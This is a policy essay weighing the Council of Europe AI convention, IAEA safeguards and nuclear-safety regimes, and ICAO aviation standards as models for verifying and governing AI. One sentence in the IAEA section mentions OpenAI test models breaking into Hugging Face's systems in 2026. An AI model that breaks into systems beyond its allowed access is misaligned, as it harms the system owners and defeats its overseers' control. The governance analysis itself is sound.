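The convention gives no international body the power to inspect AI systems or rule that a party has broken the treaty. The parties meet in a Conference of the Parties, which discusses problems, shares information and can recommend how to interpret the text. Its recommendations are not binding, though the parties should consider them in good faith. The conference has no fixed timetable, and the Council's Secretary General convenes it when necessary or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks for a meeting.

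Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI activities by public authorities and private companies. Verification therefore consists of governments reporting on themselves to one another. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they agree on. Any party can leave with about three months' notice.

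People in the Council's member states can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights, a route that does not depend on the AI convention. That court has sometimes used other treaties to interpret the older convention, so a judge could cite the AI convention in a case about, say, an algorithm that refused someone benefits without explanation. People in Canada, Japan or the United States don't have this option.

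The treaty can grow through amendments or protocols. The explanatory report reserves amendments mainly for minor technical changes, and every party must accept each one. Larger changes would come as protocols, as is usual for a framework convention. The text mentions "further instruments" on specific issues but does not list any or set a date for them.

### Signatures, ratifications and the United States

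The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, but the Union's ratification binds them under EU law.

Nobody else had ratified by late October. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, and the EU's counts only towards the five. If EU countries keep leaving the matter to the Union, those three must come from the Council's 19 other members, 15 of which have signed. If the fifth ratification arrived on 20 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Some signatories are still at an early stage. North Macedonia signed in May 2026 and planned to start by analysing how its laws would have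 to change, the Macedonian news site Meta.mk reported.

The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified. Ratification would normally require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Trump administration, in office since January 2025, has shown little interest in international rules for AI. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The convention creates no such control, so the speech did not strictly rule out ratification. In late October 2026 the Dutch database still listed the American signature.

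The text would be easy for the United States to accept. The only reservation the convention allows lets a federal country limit its obligations where its states have the power to legislate, provided that the central government is bound. This matters because California and New York have passed the main US laws on frontier AI. The United States has already joined a Council of Europe treaty with a similar clause, the 2001 cybercrime convention. The obstacle seems to be political, and weaker wording would probably not remove it.

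### Breadth bought with depth

Negotiators often have to choose between breadth (how many states join) and depth (how much the treaty changes what those states would otherwise do). The Council of Europe wanted a treaty that states outside Europe, with very different laws on privacy and business, could sign. The compromises on private companies and national security made it easier for them to join.

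Critics thought the treaty conceded too much. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned in March 2024 that such general provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who had contributed to the drafting along with other civil society groups, told Reuters that negotiators had weakened the agreement into broad principles with many caveats. She also objected to treating private companies more lightly than public bodies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, campaigns for ratification but urges governments to commit to covering the private sector in full.

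Defenders present this looseness as a strength. When North Macedonia signed, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the flexibility to fit the measures to each country's legal system, which he called crucial to putting them into effect. The drafters argued that each party understands its own circumstances best. They also expected states that start with light measures for private companies to go further as their own regulation developed. The convention sets a minimum, so no party has to weaken stricter rules.

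The negotiators weakened some provisions but strengthened the one on risk management. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), dated March, introduced its list of risk management elements with the word "should". The final text dropped the word, which made the list mandatory, although several items keep the qualifier "where appropriate".

The compromise has not yet led to broad participation. The United States and the United Kingdom, which a stricter text might have kept away, signed immediately, but neither has ratified. The convention also does little to attract other countries. It offers no access to technology or markets, and although it encourages parties to help non-parties, that help need not include money. Parties from outside the Council of Europe must also contribute to the cost of the Conference of the Parties.

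Political scientists who compared more than 200 global environmental agreements found that precise obligations tended to reduce membership, monitoring and enforcement did not, and offers of assistance attracted members. If the same is true of AI, the convention's drafters could have added inspection while keeping the duties general, or paired firmer duties with help for poorer countries. But the comparison is limited, because no environmental agreement asked states to open up a technology as closely tied to military power as AI.

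The convention may change little for a party that already has strict law, as the EU's ratification shows. The European Commission proposed implementing it in the Union exclusively through the AI Act, according to the proposal reproduced by EU Monitor. Other parties have no duty to adopt the Act's bans, tiers or fines, so the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, exaggerated when she wrote that the Act "goes global" as the convention opened for signature, a remark reported by Eunews.

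### Whether binding treaties change what states do

A binding treaty this loose raises the question of what its legal force adds. The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effect of a treaty between more than two countries. They combined the results of the 82 stronger studies in a meta-analysis.

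Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. The researchers found no measurable overall benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with studies linking it to poorer human rights practices and more child labour. In their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

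Outside trade and finance, the only design feature studied that was associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies. The AI convention relies instead on procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency, which showed no such link. Its exclusion clause lets the Conference restrict the role of a state that has left the Council of Europe after serious human rights violations, but breaking the AI convention itself does not trigger the clause.

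The negotiating body and the number of negotiators seemed to matter too. Treaties from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies and human rights organisations did not. Larger groups of negotiators tended to produce weaker results, possibly because consensus among many states dilutes a text. Fifty-seven states and the EU negotiated the AI convention in the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation.

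These results count against the convention, but there are good reasons not to treat them as conclusive. The first reason is the scale used to compare outcomes as different as tariffs and torture. The researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). Suppose one study finds that a treaty raised trade by 1 percent with a standard error of 0.1, and another finds that a treaty cut torture by 20 percent with a standard error of 10. The trade result has a Z-statistic of 10 and the torture result has one of 2, although the effect on torture is far larger. Trade results may stand out partly because trade economists have decades of detailed data.

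Many treaties are also hard to evaluate. Nearly every state has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare. A security treaty may aim to prevent an event so rare that researchers have nothing to count. Poirier and Hoffman write that treaties outside trade and finance have either failed or lacked rigorous study, but an untested treaty may still work. The link with enforcement is also a correlation. States may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and the sanctions would then appear to cause compliance that states already intended.

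The study's researchers had published their plan to compare treaties by subject and by enforcement in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which makes it less likely that they picked out these patterns afterwards. A newer working paper, *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, supports the finding on trade. It pools 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and finds a positive average effect, though the individual estimates vary widely.

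Treaties had their largest measured effects around signature. The effects of ratification were much smaller, and Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that entry into force, when a treaty becomes legally binding, had none. He concludes that treaties work mainly through the social pressure and shared norms that negotiation creates. If so, the AI convention may already have had much of whatever effect it will have, and a non-binding declaration might do almost as well.

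Another explanation is that governments often change their laws before they ratify, as North Macedonia plans to do, because ratification will bind them. A study of changes at ratification would then find little effect, even if the prospect of being bound had caused the reform. The data on timing cannot easily separate the two explanations. The study also covered only treaties, so it did not test whether declarations achieve the same thing.

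The closest precedent for the AI convention's form is the World Health Organization's framework convention on tobacco, which has a mixed record. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* found that global cigarette consumption was already falling before states adopted the treaty in 2003, and that the rate of decline did not change significantly afterward. The legal text was useful in other ways. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how the parties added a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, which entered into force in 2018, and how Uruguay relied heavily on the convention to defend its tobacco controls before a tribunal.

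The tobacco company Philip Morris brought that case over Uruguay's rules on cigarette packaging, and Uruguay won in 2016. An AI company could similarly sue a government that banned its product, claiming the ban broke an investment treaty. If the government had ratified the AI convention, it could answer that it was carrying out an international obligation to reduce risks to human rights. The tribunal might reply that the convention left the choice of a ban entirely to the government.

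## Nuclear safeguards and nuclear safety under the IAEA

The Council of Europe's AI convention relies on governments to report on themselves. People who want a firmer treaty often call for "an IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites around the world. But the agency works under two separate regimes, one for nuclear safeguards and one for nuclear safety, and the phrase doesn't distinguish between them.

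Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections meant to detect whether a government has diverted nuclear material to weapons. They are based on binding agreements, and inspectors check compliance on site. Nuclear safety concerns accidents, such as a reactor meltdown. The IAEA's safety standards are advisory, and the main treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, relies on governments reviewing each other's reports. No international official can order a government to close a dangerous reactor.

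Some AI dangers, such as a government secretly training a model for cyberattacks, resemble the problem that safeguards address. Others are closer to accidents, as when OpenAI test models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. To prevent such accidents, international inspectors would need more authority than states have ever granted the IAEA over nuclear power plants.

### The bargain behind safeguards

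The agency's 1957 Statute charged it with spreading peaceful nuclear technology and making sure that its help was not used for military purposes. Under the Statute alone, safeguards covered only the projects that the agency supported and whatever else states chose to submit. A government could put one reactor under safeguards and build an uninspected one next to it.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, went much further. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. They promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. In return, these states kept the right to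 civilian nuclear power, and the parties able to share equipment and know-how promised to do so.

A member also gains some assurance that its neighbours are not building bombs, which for many governments may matter more than help with reactors. A country that stays out can have trouble buying nuclear equipment, because the countries that sell it have agreed, in two groups separate from the IAEA, on lists of goods that they export only under safeguards. The Zangger Committee drew up its "trigger list" in meetings that began in 1971, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has issued broader guidelines since 1978, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). The suppliers can make exceptions. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, which never joined the NPT, and so opened civilian nuclear trade to it without requiring it to give up its nuclear weapons.

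### From declaration to the Security Council

Under the NPT, each state without nuclear weapons concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. It begins by declaring all its nuclear material and supplying design information for its facilities, including new ones it has decided to build. From then on, plant operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, much as a bank does with money. The agency compares the accounts with measured stocks:

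unaccounted-for material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A result well above zero can mean diversion, theft or poor measurement. Inspectors therefore check the accounts against the material itself. They count fuel assemblies, take samples, and put seals and cameras on stores so they can later tell whether anyone has opened them.

The IAEA also plans for cheating. Its safeguards glossary lists methods a state might use, including falsified shipping records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant for the duration of an inspection. The agency maps the technically plausible routes from a country's facilities to a bomb without judging whether the government wants one.

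If inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the agency's Director General reports it to the 35-state Board of Governors, which decides whether the state is in non-compliance. If it is, Article XII.C of the Statute requires the Board to report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, although the Board has considerable discretion over when to do so (ABP Live, *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, 2026).

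The Board can cut off the agency's technical assistance to a state. It can also recommend that the General Conference, where all member states sit, suspend the state's membership privileges by a two-thirds vote. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all countries, which requires nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The five permanent members are also the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

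### Grading by material

The IAEA sorts nuclear material under safeguards by how much of it a bomb would need and how quickly a state could use it. The basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The agency bases its goals for detecting a diversion on these two measures.

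| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in pure compounds, such as oxides | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
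| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the rest of the bomb. A state starting from nothing would take much longer, so the agency's schedule is deliberately cautious.

Safeguards duties are lighter for lower-risk material. Ore in a mine is outside the full accounting system. A state can also ask for an exemption for gram amounts used in instruments, or for plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238, an isotope used to heat and power spacecraft. A more concerning military exception lets a state without nuclear weapons take material out of safeguards to fuel a naval reactor, such as a submarine's, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency and promises not to use the material in explosives.

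The figures are partly a convention. An advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. They do not mark the smallest possible bomb, since the one dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency could tighten them without amending the NPT. An amendment would need the consent of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the Board. An AI treaty could likewise state the duty in its text and leave the numbers to a technical body.

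Using the table also requires little agreement on values. A democracy and a dictatorship can both accept that 8 kg of plutonium is dangerous. They disagree about who may have nuclear weapons, and the NPT settled that question by recognizing as nuclear-weapon states only those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

### What the accounts can miss

Accounting for nuclear material works well at an ordinary power reactor, where fuel arrives and leaves in assemblies that an inspector can count. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used fuel in acid and separate the plutonium. Some of the material sticks to pipes and some leaves with the waste, and nobody can measure all of it exactly.

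Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to handle roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If operators of a plant that size can measure the flow only to within 1 percent, the year's accounts are uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A thief could take 8 kg, one-thousandth of the year's plutonium, and the accounts would still look normal.

Monthly accounting makes a sudden theft easier to detect. The monthly flow is about 667 kg, so a 1 percent error is 6.7 kg, slightly less than one significant quantity (8 kg). The theft of 8 kg in a single month would therefore have a fair chance of showing up in the figures. Small thefts spread over the year would be harder to detect. If the monthly errors were random, they would partly cancel, and the uncertainty over a year would be 6.7 kg multiplied by the square root of 12, or about 23 kg. If a faulty instrument always erred in the same direction,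 the errors would add up to the full 80 kg.

Better instruments reduce the problem, but even a 0.2 percent measurement error would leave a yearly uncertainty of 16 kg, enough for two bombs by the agency's measure. The agency therefore also needs cameras, seals and frequent visits to detect diversions that the accounts could miss, and it accepts that it cannot give absolute assurance.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

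For two decades inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared, and Iraq exploited this. It was a party to the NPT, and inspectors had regularly found its declared reactor fuel in order. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with a mandate from the Security Council discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, where the agency had been checking the fuel.

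The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose whether to accept. States that accept it must report on their wider nuclear industry, from uranium mines to workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places with no declared material, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that pick up microscopic particles of uranium.

In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and made nearly 3,000 verification visits to more than 1,400 sites, as the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reported from the agency's annual statement. It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

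Of the 190 states, 182 had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 138 of those also had the Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of the 138, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For the other 63, it concluded this only for declared material, because it had not finished checking for undeclared material. It reached the same limited conclusion for 32 states without the protocol. It could reach no conclusion for 11 more, which have little or no nuclear activity and still use an old form of agreement that restricts its checks.

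In the five nuclear-weapon states, the agency inspects only facilities it selects from lists the governments supply. It also checks particular facilities in India and Pakistan, but it has no authority over their weapons programmes.

### North Korea and Syria

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal and later froze its plutonium production in return for American promises of fuel and reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

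The NPT allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A country can therefore build up its civilian nuclear industry as a member and then leave. The IAEA detected the problem in North Korea more than a decade before the country's first nuclear test, but other governments could not agree on a response that worked. Grossi told the UN General Assembly in October 2026 that North Korea's nuclear programme had continued to grow without any IAEA oversight, according to The New Indian Express.

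IAEA safeguards failed to detect a reactor in Syria. Israel bombed the building in 2007, and the agency then spent almost two decades trying to establish what it had been. In September 2026, after Syria's new government had cooperated, Grossi reported that the Assad government had been building a reactor configured to produce fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear explosion.

### Iran and the lapse of inspections

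In 2019 and 2020 inspectors used the wider access given by the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying provisionally, to visit three undeclared locations. They found particles of man-made uranium at each. In a statement published by the IAEA, Grossi told the Board that Iran either did not answer the agency's questions or gave answers that were not technically credible, and that it tried to sanitise the locations.

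On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency halted its inspections when the attacks began and at the end of the month withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, and Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November. This chronology comes from an agency report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in November 2026.

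The missing material is well above the agency's thresholds. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. At 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each. This is why Iran is often said to have had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the uranium further. The agency has said it believes more than 200 kg of the stock remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That alone would be nearly five significant quantities.

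The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. It reminded Iran of this on 30 July 2025, when verification was already overdue (IAEA, 2025). By November 2026 the delay had reached 17 months.

The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times before doing so on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. The Council is unlikely to act this time because Russia and China can veto any measure, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

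*Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman denied any non-compliance and said Iran had closed its facilities because of American and Israeli aggression. Iran's ambassador to the agency added that safe access to the bombed sites was materially impossible. This argument has some force for the period since June 2025, when two states outside the inspection process destroyed facilities that the agency was monitoring. It does not apply to the original finding, which concerned uranium traces that inspectors had found years earlier.

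Western governments also dispute that access is impossible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in November that the agency saw no technical reason why inspectors could not return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. In its report of 13 November, the agency wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency has not found that Iran moved the uranium into a weapons programme.

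### How much safeguards have achieved

The failures of safeguards are easier to see than their successes, because a government that decides against a secret programme for fear that inspectors might find it leaves no record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, and the IAEA then checked the country's account of its programme.

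It is hard to say how much inspection has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. American security guarantees probably did more than inspection to persuade West Germany and Japan not to build bombs, and bombs are expensive. Hoffman and colleagues' comparison of treaties does not help much, because new nuclear powers are rare. The cases suggest that inspectors usually notice cheating at declared sites and sometimes notice it elsewhere, but that any response depends on a divided Security Council.

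### Nuclear safety: standards and peer review

Governments have given the agency far less authority over nuclear safety than over safeguards. Its Statute lets it write safety standards, which it publishes in a hierarchy of general principles, requirements and detailed guides. The standards bind the agency in its own work and states in projects it assists, but otherwise each government decides whether to adopt them. Many do, and the European Union drew on the agency's principles in 2009 when it set binding safety duties for its member states.

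The agency also sends teams of foreign experts to examine a plant or a national regulator. They come only when a government invites them, and their findings are advisory.

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety covers civilian nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have a licensing system, give its regulator adequate powers and keep the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. Every three years the parties submit reports, ask one another written questions and meet to discuss the answers. The convention provides for no inspections or penalties. Its drafters expected governments to comply out of a shared interest in safety and a wish to avoid embarrassment in front of their peers.

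After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require that new plants be designed to prevent large releases of radioactivity and that older plants be upgraded towards the same goal. The proposal did not win enough support, and in 2015 the parties adopted the aim as a non-binding declaration instead.

States moved much faster after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force on 27 October. A party must notify other states of an accident that could spread significant radioactivity across a border and give them the information they need to limit the harm.

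Several things besides the shock made this speed possible. The duty was narrow and easy to meet, and it did not require any government to change how it ran its reactors. The convention needed only three states to enter into force. Negotiators could also start from the voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents that the agency had published the year before. Those guidelines had attracted little notice until the disaster gave governments a reason to make them binding. AI regulators could prepare in the same way by agreeing now on a voluntary format for reporting incidents, which a treaty could later make compulsory.

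The two safety conventions also show that states take longer to agree on more demanding duties. After Chernobyl, they took five months to agree to tell their neighbours about an accident, but eight years to agree on rules for preventing one, and those rules were loose.

Neither convention was designed for war. Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, since March 2022. In October 2026 Grossi described frequent power losses there, limited diesel for the backup generators, and military activity that threatened the staff.

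### Uranium and chips

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also argue that private companies lead AI development and that software is hard to detect.

The last objection concerns material accounting, which is central to nuclear safeguards. Accounting works because the stock falls when someone removes plutonium. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, so the accounts would show no loss. Every new bomb also needs its own plutonium, whereas a developer who has trained a model once can run it wherever there are enough chips. Inspectors would therefore have to find a forbidden model before its training finished, or very soon after.

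Supporters reply that training the largest models is hard to hide because of its physical scale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that each of the dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. The same paper estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-class chips (a leading type when the paper appeared) and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the biggest nuclear power stations produce.

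These are good reasons to think authorities could find the very largest projects. But a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium. The chip can be used again after the work is done, and the amount of training it can do depends on how long it runs.

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity. Each chip then contributes about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, so a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 8,000 chips for a year or 32,000 for three months. If a country had a million such chips and could account for them only to within 1 percent, 10,000 could be missing, enough to complete that run in under ten months.

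The result is similar to that of the plutonium plant, but the cause is different. Chips have serial numbers, so an honestly kept register could be exact, and a gap would point to smuggling or careless records. It is harder to know what the declared chips are used for. A data centre can run a chatbot in the morning and train a prohibited model at night, and counting its chips would not reveal this. Researchers have proposed technical checks on how chips are used, but no treaty uses them yet.

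The amount of computing that counts as dangerous would also change, because better algorithms reduce how much a given capability requires. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, will be as dangerous in 2050 as in 1977. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges that its proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

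### Dangers that states dispute

When governments negotiated the NPT, everyone knew what nuclear weapons did, because atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and the nuclear powers had carried out hundreds of tests. But experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will become, and governments that doubt the danger will not open their data centres to inspectors.

Supporters answer that tests can supply some of the missing evidence. Evaluators can measure whether a model helps a novice plan how to make a pathogen or breaks into a protected computer network, and experts from several governments can repeat the test. This is a reasonable basis for a treaty's top tier, though a weaker one than the physics behind nuclear safeguards. A test can show that a model has a dangerous skill but not that it lacks one, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions.

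Governments may not need complete agreement before they start regulating AI. The IAEA accepted its significant quantities as provisional planning figures, and they have guided inspections ever since. States could likewise adopt a provisional first list of dangerous AI capabilities. But the nuclear figures lasted partly because they needed little revision, and AI thresholds would need far more.

### Who would submit to inspection

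Critics have called the NPT unfair since the start because it privileges five states over all others, and India gave this as a reason for refusing to join. An AI treaty limited to countries that already have advanced chips or models could create a similar hierarchy.

Copying the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states would also cause a practical problem for AI. The IAEA tries to stop weapons from spreading to new states, so it can be useful while barely inspecting the five recognized nuclear powers. An AI regime that let the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, volunteer a few sites for inspection would miss most of the danger it was created to control. A closer precedent for inspecting them would be the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let each side inspect the other's missile bases.

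Early attempts at nuclear control give little reason to expect such openness soon. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead and rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, argue that the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like.

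Hatz views the comparison more favorably. A precedent can be useful because it failed, or because it shows that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of their most powerful technology. On this view, the Baruch Plan makes international control of AI a respectable subject for negotiation, even if it also shows how the talks might go wrong.

Iran's experience points to a newer obstacle. An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman accused Grossi of letting the agency's technical reports be used to help justify military action, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA's Grossi urges diplomacy, inspections with Iran* (2026). Whether or not that charge is fair, a government that declares the location and design of a sensitive site gives that information to an organisation whose members include its rivals. Some strategists already propose that AI powers deter one another by threatening each other's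 AI infrastructure. A state that took such threats seriously would hesitate to give inspectors a full list of its data centres unless the treaty also protected those sites from attack.

### What the head of the IAEA thinks

In July 2026 Grossi told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He said the world of algorithms was so complex that it was almost impossible to grasp what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone treat it all as one thing and pretend to manage it.

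RIA Novosti presented this in its headline as opposition to global control of AI, but his full answer was a little more open. He wanted a practical approach based on some common criteria and thought it important to work with the leading companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. He added that he was generally optimistic about AI.

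His objection is stronger against a treaty covering every algorithm than against one confined to the largest training runs, which only a handful of companies can afford. Common criteria and cooperation with companies would also fit the nuclear safety regime better than the safeguards regime. Under safeguards, the agency deals with plant operators every day, but the government bears the obligations and answers to the Board.

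## Civil aviation standards under the Chicago Convention

Civil aviation already has the kind of common criteria that Grossi wants for AI, under the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Governments signed this treaty, usually called the Chicago Convention, on 7 December 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites, but ICAO does not license airlines or inspect their aircraft. Each government regulates its own airlines, and other governments admit those airlines' planes if the regulation meets ICAO's standards. Some researchers want to copy this arrangement for AI, partly because it would keep foreign inspectors out of the leading companies.

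### How ICAO makes rules

Under the *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation*, every state has exclusive sovereignty over its airspace, and a foreign airline needs the state's permission to run a scheduled service there. Article 37 requires ICAO to adopt Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) on matters such as airworthiness, pilot licences, air traffic control and accident investigation. A state must either follow a standard or declare that it does not. Recommended practices are only advice. ICAO publishes the SARPs as annexes to the convention.

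Under Article 90, ICAO's Council must approve an annex by a two-thirds vote. The Council now has 36 states, elected by the full membership, so approval takes 24 votes. Once it approves the text, the Council sends it to every member. Governments that do nothing are treated as accepting the annex, which takes effect after three months, or a longer period that the Council sets, unless a majority of members (97 of the 193) register their disapproval.

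Amending the convention itself is much harder. Two-thirds of the Assembly, where every member has a vote, must approve the change, and at least two-thirds of all members must then ratify it. Even then, it binds only those that have ratified it. In 1995 the Assembly approved an amendment that only added Arabic to the languages of the official text, and it had still not entered into force in 2006, according to that year's edition of ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation*.

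An AI treaty could use the annex procedure to change a compute threshold in a few months, but the technical work before the vote takes longer. ICAO typically takes about two years to go from a first proposal to an adopted standard, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

States can also opt out of individual standards. If a government lets pilots fly with weaker eyesight than the standard requires, Article 38 obliges it to notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO must tell every other member. The pilots' licences must list the shortfall, and the pilots may not fly abroad without permission from the countries they enter. Article 33 obliges members to recognise each other's pilot licences if they meet the standards. The same rule covers certificates of airworthiness, which show that an aircraft is fit to fly.

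A government that dislikes a rule can depart from it without leaving the treaty, but it loses the automatic right to have other members accept its certificates. This is probably why so many states tolerate rules that as few as 24 governments can adopt. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the standards as "presumptively binding" on ICAO's members in its account of how it rates foreign regulators.

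The convention does not apply to state aircraft, which Article 3 defines as those used in military, customs and police services. These aircraft may not fly over another country without its authorisation. Governments must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft. The convention does not restrict states affected by a war.

Governments needed little agreement on values to accept all this, since they all want planes to land safely. They did disagree about money, and the delegates in Chicago could not settle who would have the right to fly which commercial routes, so they left most of that to later deals between pairs of countries. AI negotiators could similarly agree on safety tests first and leave disputes over trade and market share to other talks.

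### Audits, ratings and banned airlines

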